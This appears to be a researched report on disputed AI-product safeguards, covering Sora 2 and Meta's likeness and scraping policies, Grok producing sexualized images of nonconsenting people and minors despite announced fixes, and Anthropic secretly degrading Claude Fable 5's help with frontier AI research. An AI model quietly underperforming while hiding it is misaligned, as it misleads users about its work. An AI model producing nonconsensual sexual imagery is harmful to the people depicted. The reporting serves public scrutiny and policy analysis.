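The joint statement doesn't say how often the old filters failed or how much better the new ones were, and it names no outside tester. OpenAI promised to respond quickly to complaints. This helps performers who have an agent and a union to watch for videos of them, but the performer is still responsible for finding the videos. Sean Astin, the union's president, called opt-in "the only way to do business" and said the policy "must be durable." He wanted Congress to put it into law through the NO FAKES Act, a bill against unauthorized digital replicas, which OpenAI also supports.

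Neither rule protected dead people, because a person's likeness is not copyrighted and the dead cannot opt in. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. changing his "I Have a Dream" speech, Michael Jackson stealing someone's chicken nuggets, and Robin Williams talking on a park bench. Williams's daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending her videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI agreed to take down the fake videos of King after his estate complained about "disrespectful depictions." In practice, families had to complain to opt a dead relative out, which favored those with an estate that could get OpenAI's attention.

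The new rules were not in place for long. In late March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it brought in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). By then OpenAI had a three-year agreement with Disney that would have let users make videos with characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. Disney had also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Both plans ended when the app was discontinued, before any money changed hands. The reported reasons for the closure were commercial, so it does not show whether the safeguards worked.

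### Muse Image and public Instagram accounts

Meta launched Muse Image, the first image generator from Meta Superintelligence Labs, on July 7, 2026. Users could make pictures with it in the Meta AI app, Instagram and WhatsApp. One feature let them mention any public Instagram account in a prompt and generate images based on it. *Meta deactivates feature that let you generate AI images* (Moon, 2026) called the results deepfakes. Meta had included every public account by default, and people who objected had to find the setting and switch it off.

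Organizations that had been involved in the Sora dispute nine months earlier responded quickly. On Wednesday the talent agency CAA, which had signed the joint statement with OpenAI, called on Meta to protect people's likenesses better (Ray, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026). On Thursday SAG-AFTRA said it was unacceptable to use people's photos this way without their explicit prior consent (ABC Color, *Sindicato de actores de EE.UU. exige a Meta permiso para usar imágenes*, 2026). The union also urged its members to opt out and said the default put an unfair burden on users (The Express Tribune, *SAG-AFTRA urges members to opt out as Meta faces backlash*, 2026).

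People outside Hollywood objected too. In Australia, the independent member of parliament Allegra Spender opted out and criticized Meta for including people's photos automatically, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). Unlike actors, most people with public Instagram accounts don't make a living from their appearance or have organizations to protect it, but they had as much reason to worry about what a stranger or classmate might make from their pictures.

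Meta gave in to the backlash on Friday afternoon and removed the feature. *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) quotes a spokesperson's statement that it had "missed the mark." The company said it had wanted to give people control over whether others could use their public content this way. It had built such a control, which shows that someone at Meta expected some people to object, so the default was, at least in part, another risk the company accepted.

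Meta removed the ability to mention someone else's account in Muse Image but did not withdraw the generator. *Introducing Muse Image* (Meta, 2026), the launch announcement to which the company added its statement, still lists the generator as available, with versions for Facebook, Messenger and advertisers on the way. Some headlines gave the impression that Meta had withdrawn the whole product. Stan (2026), in *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash*, reported that Meta had pulled the tool from Instagram and the Meta AI app three days after launch.

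Meta also kept a less visible use of the same material. It can still train its AI models on public Instagram and Facebook posts, as the Associated Press noted that November in a report republished by The Free Speech Center as *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). Training draws on far more people's photos than the withdrawn feature could have in three days, but it doesn't produce a picture of a particular person that they can find and post in anger.

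### Meta's terms for business accounts

Three months later, Meta tried something broader through new commercial terms, due to take effect on October 30, 2026. The terms would have applied to businesses that run pages, advertise or send marketing messages on its platforms, many of them news publishers. By accepting, these businesses would have authorized Meta to use "web scrapers, bots, robots, spiders, crawlers" and similar software to collect material from websites associated with their products or services. The clause would also have allowed Meta to create "test credentials" for access, which might have covered pages behind a login. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduces the clause at length.

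Another sentence in the terms permitted Meta to use any of the material to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, asked three legal experts to review the terms and reported on October 15 that Meta could use them to argue it was allowed to train AI on news sites.

This was stricter than an opt-out default. In *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (2026), the blogger Nick Heer pointed out that the only apparent way for a business to refuse was to delete its Meta accounts. He also suggested a motive. AI companies often defend training on copyrighted work as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, and courts have given them mixed results. A company with signed permission doesn't need that defense, so the terms could have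 been valuable to Meta in court even if it never crawled a newspaper's website again. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued instead that by asking for permission, Meta was admitting that it needed it, while using its market power to compel publishers to give it.

Meta denied any such plan. Its spokesman Andy Stone wrote on October 16 that the update was meant to help Meta pull accurate information about products sold on other websites for ads and recommendations, and was "not about scraping news sites." That day the News/Media Alliance (2026), a trade group for publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal," and Meta published a revision that removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products."

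The revision kept most of what publishers disliked. *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again* (Heer, 2026) quotes Nieman Lab's finding that the new wording still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid. Removing one verb from a list that includes "develop" and "improve" may not change much, since a company can improve an AI product by training it. The limit to advertising and business products was a bigger change, though Meta also sells AI tools to advertisers.

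Meta backed down in stages over the next three weeks. The dates below come mainly from the chronology in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026).

| Dates (2026) | Pressure from outside | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 15–16 | Nieman Lab's report; protests from publishers | Removes "train" and narrows the permitted uses |
| October 21–23 | UK politicians and German publishers appeal to regulators | Moves the start date from October 30 to November 20 |
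| October 27–28 | Senator Adam Schiff tells Meta to scrap the terms; a Norwegian court suspends them | Promises to consult publishers first, even if this takes longer |
| October 30–November 5 | The UK competition regulator opens an investigation | Takes the terms down and pauses them with no new date |

Some accounts, including *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta's New AI Training Terms. Now, They're On Pause* (Cole, 2026), place the removal of "train" after the first delay. Nieman Lab had reported the removal by October 17, nearly a week before that delay, so the table's order is almost certainly right.

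Unlike in the other two cases, courts, politicians and a regulator added to the public pressure. The Norwegian court acted at the request of 180 media companies. A court in Brazil also blocked the terms. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, joined Schiff, a Democrat, in asking Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw them. The UK regulator, the CMA (2026), said Meta had announced its first delay after "active engagement" with its officials, which suggests that private contact with a regulator mattered at least as much as press criticism. The CMA is investigating whether Meta holds a dominant position and would be abusing it by imposing such terms on businesses that can't easily leave.

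Meta paused the terms before they took effect, so it collected nothing under them. The publishers fared better than the studios had with OpenAI, whose users could use the characters for at least three days. But Meta did not withdraw the terms, and said it would give an update after its consultation. The Norwegian publishers' association called Meta's assurances insufficient. It wanted the company to respect publishers' objections to scraping, to use journalism in AI products only under separate, voluntary and paid agreements, and not to demote publishers who refused to sign.

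### Bargaining or misjudgment

After three such reversals, readers may suspect that the companies planned them. A negotiator who wants $50 may first ask for $100, and the other side then feels it has won something when the price comes down. OpenAI and Meta may likewise have claimed everything at first, waited to see who objected, and given back only as much as they had to. They may instead have misjudged how people would react and then hurried to limit the damage.

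A company might behave this way without any plan to bargain, simply because retreating is cheap. Suppose that a broad default brings a company 5 units of benefit in its first days, whatever happens next. If nobody forces a retreat, the company gains another 100. If it has to retreat, it loses 10 in embarrassment and extra work. These numbers are invented, and they measure the result against asking for permission first. If *p* is the chance that the default survives, the company comes out ahead on average when

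5 + 100*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0,

which is true whenever *p* is above about 4.5 percent. The company can expect to lose the argument nineteen times in twenty and still do better by not asking. If lawsuits and investigations raise the cost of a retreat from 10 to 200, *p* has to be above 65 percent. On this reasoning, an apology after three days does little to discourage the next broad default, while an injunction might.

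Meta's commercial terms best support the bargaining reading. Meta conceded a word, then three weeks, then a consultation, each time giving up the least that might have ended the dispute. If the update was about product listings, as Stone said, Meta would have given up almost nothing by excluding news sites from the clause on the first day. But corporate lawyers also habitually use broad wording to cover uses nobody has thought of yet. And if this was a strategy, it went badly, since Meta ended up with court orders in two countries, a competition investigation and no new terms.

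OpenAI's reversal on Sora 2 looks only partly planned. The company knew about the objection in advance and gained users while the permissive rule lasted. It later reached an agreement with Disney, and a company with the top app in the App Store can negotiate from a stronger position than one with only a demonstration video. But Altman's post does not read like an offer prepared in advance. The controls were not ready, and he wrote that the revenue sharing would take "some trial and error to figure out." OpenAI seems to have expected a dispute over the characters but not decided what to do if it had to give way.

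Muse Image looks most like a misjudgment. Meta already had a setting that let people refuse, so it could have offered to make refusal the default and let enthusiasts opt in. That would have been the natural fallback if Meta had been bargaining, but it scrapped the feature instead. Perhaps it had no fallback, or perhaps it concluded that a tool for making pictures of the few people who volunteer wasn't worth having. The misjudgment is odd because by July 2026 Meta had watched OpenAI give way to the same agency and the same union, and had seen the trouble that Grok's image editing caused xAI.

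Internal documents would largely settle whether the company was bargaining or had misjudged the reaction. A launch memo that listed an opt-in version as the next step if criticism grew would suggest bargaining, as would a target number of users or videos to reach before any change. A forecast of little objection would suggest misjudgment. Engineers' records would also help, because a company that planned to retreat would probably have built the stricter setting before launch. Outsiders without these records can still check how quickly the replacement appeared. A finished opt-in control released within a day or two of the backlash was probably ready beforehand.

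A company's later choices are also evidence, because one that misjudged its public should choose a more cautious default the second time. Meta did not do so between July and October, though different teams may have been responsible. Its consultation with publishers will be another test. If the revised terms give each business a real choice, Meta will have moved to the position its critics wanted. If Meta only narrows the scraping permission slightly and businesses still cannot refuse it, the first draft will look much more like an opening bid.

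## Partial fixes under pressure from regulators: Grok's image editing

Meta ended the dispute over Muse Image by removing the feature, which anyone could confirm by opening Instagram. Six months earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had faced a much more serious complaint, that its chatbot Grok was undressing real people in photographs. xAI kept the feature and restricted it in steps during January 2026, while journalists and researchers tested the results. Their tests show how far a company's announced correction can differ from a working one, which outsiders can confirm by using the product.

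People can use Grok in four places. Two are on X, the social network xAI owns, where the @Grok account answers users in public and a chat window lets them talk to Grok privately. The other two are a standalone app and a website, both run by xAI. A safeguard in one of these places does not necessarily apply in the others.

In *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, traces the problem to August 2025, when xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that could generate adult content on the website, including full nudity. Grok's account on X could also alter photos, and during December users increasingly asked it to undress people. Anyone could make the request under a stranger's post, and the altered picture appeared there as a public reply. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026)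 reported that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days from that date, the account posted more than 4.4 million images, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

### How researchers estimated the scale

In the first large study, AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) used an AI model to label a collection of Grok's images and checked 100 of them by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, then followed Grok's account for 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and colleagues took their totals from an analytics company. They used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify which were sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves.

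The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) extrapolated its estimate from a random sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its figures. Musk sued the center in 2023 over its earlier research on X. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending when the new estimate appeared.

| Researchers | Period | Images examined | Result |
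|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25–January 1 | 20,000, collected without a content filter | 53 percent showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | 24 hours in the week of January 5 | Those the account posted that day | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1–7, applied to the total for December 31–January 8 | 525,000 | At least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, sexualized women |
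| CCDH | December 29–January 8 | 20,000, chosen at random | 65 percent, or about 3 million, sexualized men, women or children |

The percentages differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only women, while the center included men and children and treated any picture of a person in swimwear or underwear as sexualized. The two narrower counts are fairly close when converted to daily rates, with Oh's figure at about 160,000 images a day and the Times estimate at about 200,000.

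None of the four estimates measures consent. The center did not examine the original photos or the requests, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes, so its total may include people who wanted such a picture of themselves. Bouchaud's data suggest that this was not the usual case. Of the replies that called on Grok, 97.5 percent were to someone else's post, but that figure covers every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

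The number of images of children is the least certain. The center found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, even if the center classified every image correctly. In Bouchaud's collection, which was the same size but mostly covered the days before the surge, the AI model flagged about 2 percent of the images as showing someone 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked those by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, but the center's figure was an estimate, not a minimum, and it counted sexualized images, which is a broader category than the legal one. Still, even Bouchaud's lower share, applied to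 all the images Grok posted in early January, would mean thousands of such images.

### The first responses and the paywall

Grok generated the first apology. In late December its account posted regrets about sexualized images of two young girls. The Nation (2026) quotes another automatic post, which announced "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent repairs. A chatbot can produce such a message whether or not any engineer is working on the fault. Ashley St. Clair, a plaintiff, said in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* that Grok had confirmed she did not consent and promised to stop, but then kept producing increasingly explicit images.

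Musk responded on January 3 by warning users that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He and xAI also said they were removing illegal material from X, permanently suspending accounts and working with the police. CNN reported that Grok's replies were still full of images sexualizing women.

Musk's warning implies that Grok is like a photo editor, and that the user is responsible for the result. AI Forensics objects that a social network only hosts what its users upload, whereas xAI's model generates these images and xAI decides which requests to refuse. The two positions are partly compatible, because a court can punish a user who requests an illegal image and the public can still expect xAI to refuse the request.

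X next limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues, or January 9 according to AI Forensics. The number of images fell sharply, but a drop would be expected even with no change to the model, because verified users had made only 22 percent of the images before the paywall and made practically all of them afterward. Subscribers could still make the same requests, and the app and website remained open to everyone. The Nation quoted a British activist who called the $8 monthly subscription "the monetization of abuse."

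A paywall can provide some protection, since people may behave better when a company holds their payment details. But paying users can still do the harm, and in this case users could reach a free alternative with one click.

### The restrictions of January 14

On January 14, X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. This time the limit also applied to paying subscribers, according to DW. X also announced geoblocking, which turns off a function based on the user's location, for places where such images are illegal, but did not name those places.

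The omission mattered in Britain, where sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime, but creating or requesting one did not become a crime until February 6, according to Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator. X's promise, read strictly, might have allowed British users to keep generating such images in private for another three weeks.

The correction largely worked in public replies on X. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half in late December to below 10 percent on January 13 and 14. Conger and colleagues reported a week later that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

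The AI Forensics measurement doesn't show which step caused the improvement. AI Forensics made it on the day of the announcement or just before, so xAI had probably begun restricting the tool earlier. The paywall had also changed who was using the tool, and subscribers may have wanted different pictures from the people who arrived after New Year.

New limits also do not remove images already posted, so they do little for the people pictured in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reported that 29 percent of the sexualized images of minors it had identified remained online after X added its technical blocks.

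### What testers found in the app and on the website

WIRED tested Grok's app and website right after the announcement and found that both still seemed able to undress people and generate pornography, according to a copy of its report, *Elon Musk's Grok 'Undressing' Problem Isn't Fixed*. Some users, though, said they could no longer make such images. Journalists at the Guardian used the standalone app to turn photos of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and could post the videos on X with no sign of moderation, as Diciu reported for the British broadcaster LBC. The Guardian's result undermines the distinction between a public and a private tool, because users could make a video in the app, where the limits did not apply, and then publish it on X, where they did.

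On January 19 AI Forensics analyzed 2,000 user conversations with Grok. The "overwhelming" majority of the content depicted nudity or sexual activity, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026). Some of it showed politicians or people who appeared to be minors. AI Forensics passed its findings to French regulators. The policy brief does not explain how the group selected the conversations, so we can conclude that Grok still made such material, but not how often. Some of the rest may have been lawful adult content of the kind Spicy Mode was built to produce.

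A reporter for The Verge later tested Grok on photos of himself. The chatbot removed his clothes for free in the app, on the website and in the chat window inside X, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. This is the clearest evidence that, even on X, the fix that worked applied mainly to Grok's public account.

Reuters published the most systematic test on February 3 as *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, but not full nudity or sex acts, and made up scenarios in which the person pictured had not consented. LexisNexis' republished copy, *Elon Musk's Grok still produces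 sexualised images at times*, gives the counts.

| Dates | Requests | Sexualized images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82 percent |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67 percent |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. When Grok did not produce the requested picture, the reason was often unclear. Sometimes it returned an error message or a picture of somebody else, and it described the request as inappropriate in only seven cases.

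Reuters could not tell whether the lower rate in the second round came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. A gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if Grok had not changed, so the test is weak evidence of improvement. It is much stronger evidence that the problem persisted. Some first-round requests may have reached Grok before the new limits were fully in place, but the second round came two weeks after the announcement, and about two-thirds of its requests succeeded.

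The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. The Reuters reporters disguised nothing and told Grok outright that the person in the photo objected. Their requests were therefore easier to block than those from the users Riana Pfefferkorn described to PBS, who find creative ways around guardrails even when a company tries in good faith to stop them.

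X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about the images. xAI repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies." X had said in its January announcement that it had "zero tolerance" for nonconsensual nudity and child sexual exploitation. Neither statement disputed any particular count.

Outsiders can only partly test these fixes. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the group AlgorithmWatch into such images on the network, a problem that extends well beyond Grok. Journalists can check whether a request succeeds on a given day, but they need the company's help to learn how many other people's requests succeed. The tests from January and early February also cannot show how Grok behaves at the end of 2026.

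### Warnings inside X and xAI

xAI has published nothing like OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o to explain how it reviewed Grok's image editing before releasing it. Most of what is known comes from current and former employees who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

A Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, found that xAI had embraced sexualized material to make Grok more popular and had ignored internal warnings. In spring 2025 the company asked staff who prepared its training data to sign a waiver accepting that they would work with sexual, violent and other disturbing content. According to heise online's *Media report*, which summarizes the Post's findings, safety teams at X repeatedly told management in meetings and messages that its AI tools could let users create sexual images of children or celebrities, which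 is almost exactly what happened.

xAI's own safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen people doing similar work. CNN reported that the team lost several more people in the weeks before the surge. A single source told CNN that Musk had pushed back against guardrails for Grok. Former employees gave The Verge a similar account, one of them saying that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company," according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. People who have left a company may judge it harshly, and such a small team would still have had some safeguards to look after. But the accounts agree with one another and with the way the product behaved.

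The warnings at X make this a clearer case of an overruled warning than GPT-4o. It was also partly an accepted risk, because xAI chose both to build a mode for nudity and to let users edit photos of strangers. AI Forensics stresses that users needed no tricks to combine the two, so xAI can hardly claim that the result was unforeseeable.

Musk has long campaigned against "woke" AI and what he calls censorship. One former xAI employee said that Musk saw safety measures as a form of censorship, and his critics describe his reasons in similar terms. The objection has some merit against broad filters, which can block satire, art and lawful erotica between adults. Ofcom also said that it would not routinely ask a court to block a website, partly because of the effect on freedom of expression. But the censorship objection is a weak defense of the images at issue, because the person in the photo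 has an interest too, and refusing to undress a stranger leaves the user free to say anything about them.

### Regulators acted before and after the fix

Governments responded faster than they had to Sora 2 or GPT-4o. French authorities opened an investigation on January 2. On January 5 a European Commission spokesman told reporters, "This is not spicy. This is illegal," according to Fortune (2026). Ofcom contacted X the same day and demanded an explanation by January 9. X met that deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X had also put up the paywall by then, but Ofcom still opened a formal investigation on January 12.

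Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok by that date, and the Philippines also blocked it. California's attorney general began an investigation on January 14, the same day X broadened its restrictions, and two days later ordered xAI to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to the company to ask how it would prevent such images.

The sequence suggests that regulators, or the fear of them, influenced X's decisions, though users, victims and journalists were pressing the company at the same time. An effective block cuts a company off from all its users in a country, which gives a government more leverage than critics get from angry posts. That leverage lasts only as long as the block. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted theirs after the January 14 announcement, and Ofcom called the new limits "a welcome development," while Reuters was finding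 that Grok still fulfilled most of its reporters' requests. The Commission was more cautious, saying it would assess the changes carefully, and it opened its own investigation on January 26.

### Whether X had to assess the risk first

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content and to take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. Ofcom set out to establish, among other things, whether X had updated its assessment before making any significant change to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). X could be in breach if it made such a change without first updating the assessment, even if it later removed every illegal picture.

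The dispute will probably depend on what counts as significant. X could argue that Grok was already on the network and could already make pictures, so December mainly changed how people used it. But a tool that lets any user alter any stranger's photo and publish the result beneath it exposes people who have never used Grok. That looks like a new risk to the platform's users, however much or little the software changed.

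The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X has published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle, who examined them for a forthcoming study, found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" that X's controls were managing. According to AI Forensics, the reports discuss generative AI in general as a source of risk but don't name Grok. Vergnolle argues that they should have covered every variant of Grok, because each is either part of X or a related system. X might argue that Grok is a separate product. If the European Commission disagrees with Vergnolle, a platform could leave its riskiest feature out of its risk report by having a sister company build it.

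### Where the law stopped

British law covered Grok on X much better than Grok elsewhere. In February Ofcom explained that the Online Safety Act applies to services where users share content with one another, to search services and to services that publish pornography. The Act does not cover a chatbot that does none of these things. Even when it does cover a chatbot, it generally does not cover images the chatbot makes without searching the web, unless they are pornographic or other users can see them. Services that publish pornography must check users' ages, which protects children from viewing the images but does not protect the people shown in them.

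Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, but it was still considering whether to investigate xAI over age checks. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate case against X and xAI on February 3. That case covers how they developed Grok and whether they built in suitable safeguards.

AI Forensics found the same gap in the EU, where the Digital Services Act applied to X but not to Grok's website and apps. It warned that pressure on X would leave the harmful functions available on Grok.com. The company's fixes closely followed that legal boundary. They were strongest in public replies, where several laws applied, and weakest in the app and on the website. The company may have started with public replies because it was in a hurry and they did the most visible harm, rather than for legal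 reasons. But that explains the order of the fixes better than it explains why Grok was still complying in private two weeks later.

### The cases in December 2026

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission has reached a decision. In October Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that accounts without a completed age check could see pornography on X under certain conditions, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without making a finding on them. Ofcom was still gathering evidence on the remaining duties and hoped to publish an update before the end of the year. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10 percent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

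A prompt partial fix can also make it harder for a regulator to act quickly. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while a breach continues. Even a temporary order requires evidence that a breach is likely, which takes nearly as much work to gather as the evidence for a full order. In an October letter titled *Online Safety Act*, Ofcom director Griffiths (2026) suggested that Parliament consider letting the regulator order interim measures itself in urgent cases. With that power, Ofcom might have required X to switch off the editing of real people's photos in the first week of January and to show that its safeguards worked before restoring it.

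The Commission's investigation was also unresolved on December 3, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether the EU can enforce its law even where the content is most plainly illegal. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones. That seems right for the pictures on X, since the law already required X to assess and reduce the risk. The case for the ban is stronger for Grok's app and website, which the Digital Services Act did not cover and where Grok continued to undress people in images after X had announced its fix.

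## Disclosure corrected after launch: Claude Fable 5 and late safety reports

xAI's critics had to test Grok to learn how weak its safeguards were. Five months later, Anthropic caused an outcry with a safeguard that it had added on its own initiative and described in its own documentation. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a system card disclosing that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some AI research, without telling the user. Within two days Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

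### The visible safeguards

Fable 5 is the restricted version of a model that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release without limits. Anthropic gave the less restricted version, Mythos 5, only to vetted partners. In April the company had withheld an earlier model of this class, Claude Mythos, because it was so good at hacking, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*.

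Anthropic screens Fable 5's traffic with classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests on certain topics. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model less capable of dangerous work. It does the same when someone seems to be distilling it, or training another model on its answers. Anthropic's apps notify the user which model responded. Developers whose software uses the API receive a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into automatic switching.

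The filters were very broad. A journalist at Understanding AI triggered a downgrade by asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" Anthropic later confirmed in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

### The hidden safeguard

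Page 13 of the 319-page system card described one more safeguard, against helping with "frontier LLM development," which means building the most advanced large language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the description, but *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the original passage. Its examples of restricted work were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), systems that spread training across many computers, and machine learning chip design.

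For these requests, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The passage named three methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user cannot see.
- Steering vectors change the numbers inside the model as it works, which pushes it toward or away from a certain behavior.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adds a small set of trained weights that alters the model's answers without retraining all of it.

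According to the passage, these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. Some press accounts got this wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the program would default to a less capable model, which describes the later version.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. A much larger figure, up to 5 percent, also circulated, but it referred to sessions in which the visible safeguards had switched models. It came from the launch announcement, which said that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback.

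The 0.03 percent average understates the effect on the affected organizations. If nearly all the affected traffic came from 0.1 percent of organizations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the responses to about 30 percent of their requests. If they used Claude ten times as much as the average customer, the share would still have been 3 percent.

Anthropic cited safety, saying it feared speeding up AI development overall, and in particular helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards. It admitted it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical measure would also stop people who ignore the terms.

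Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains some evidence that this concern was not urgent. It concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's research staff and had not doubled the pace of the company's AI progress. A model can speed up research without reaching either threshold, so the safeguard did not contradict that finding. But Anthropic was restricting a capability it had judged to be well short of its danger level.

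### What researchers objected to

The most practical objection was that hidden degradation makes research results unreliable. If an engineer asks Fable 5 to speed up a training program and the new version is no faster, the engineer cannot tell whether the idea was bad or the model's output was deliberately degraded. Scientists who publish comparisons of models face the same problem, since a low score for Fable 5 might reflect its ability or an undisclosed intervention.

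A visible switch between models makes benchmark scores easier to explain. In Anthropic's own results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent and Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent. Anthropic could explain the difference because it knew that 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 had silently given worse answers in those attempts, an outside tester would have seen only the lower score.

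A restricted model can still be hard to evaluate when its restrictions are visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. These testers did know that their results were incomplete.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, objected mainly that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that a model that becomes less intelligent "without notifying me is categorically misaligned AI." He accepted that Anthropic could openly restrict cybersecurity and biology, even if the filters were frustrating.

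This loss of trust could affect far more than the few requests involved. Language models often give poor answers for ordinary reasons, and most researchers who suspected interference would have been wrong, but without a notice they had no way to rule it out.

Other critics saw a commercial motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype that labs use to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still allowed itself to use its top model for frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, joked that Claude would become "a bit dumb" when asked about the AI side of Alzheimer's research. His example overstates the policy's scope, since the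 policy was aimed at the infrastructure for building large language models.

The safety and commercial motives are hard to separate, because a company that fears faster AI progress and a company that wants to stay ahead would both withhold this help from competitors. Howard's point is therefore the strongest of these objections. Anthropic was restraining others without restraining its own research, and in February 2026 it had dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It could reply that its safeguards are better than its competitors', but it would then be judging its own safeguards.

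Howard proposed the reverse, that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier research while everyone else kept access. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. That would be true only until a competitor used the model to help build a better one.

### Why Anthropic hid it

*Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* includes a statement from Anthropic's developer account on X, copied by ClaudeDevs, explaining the company's choice of hidden safeguards. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic said, and that takes time. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives (harmless requests that the filter catches by mistake).

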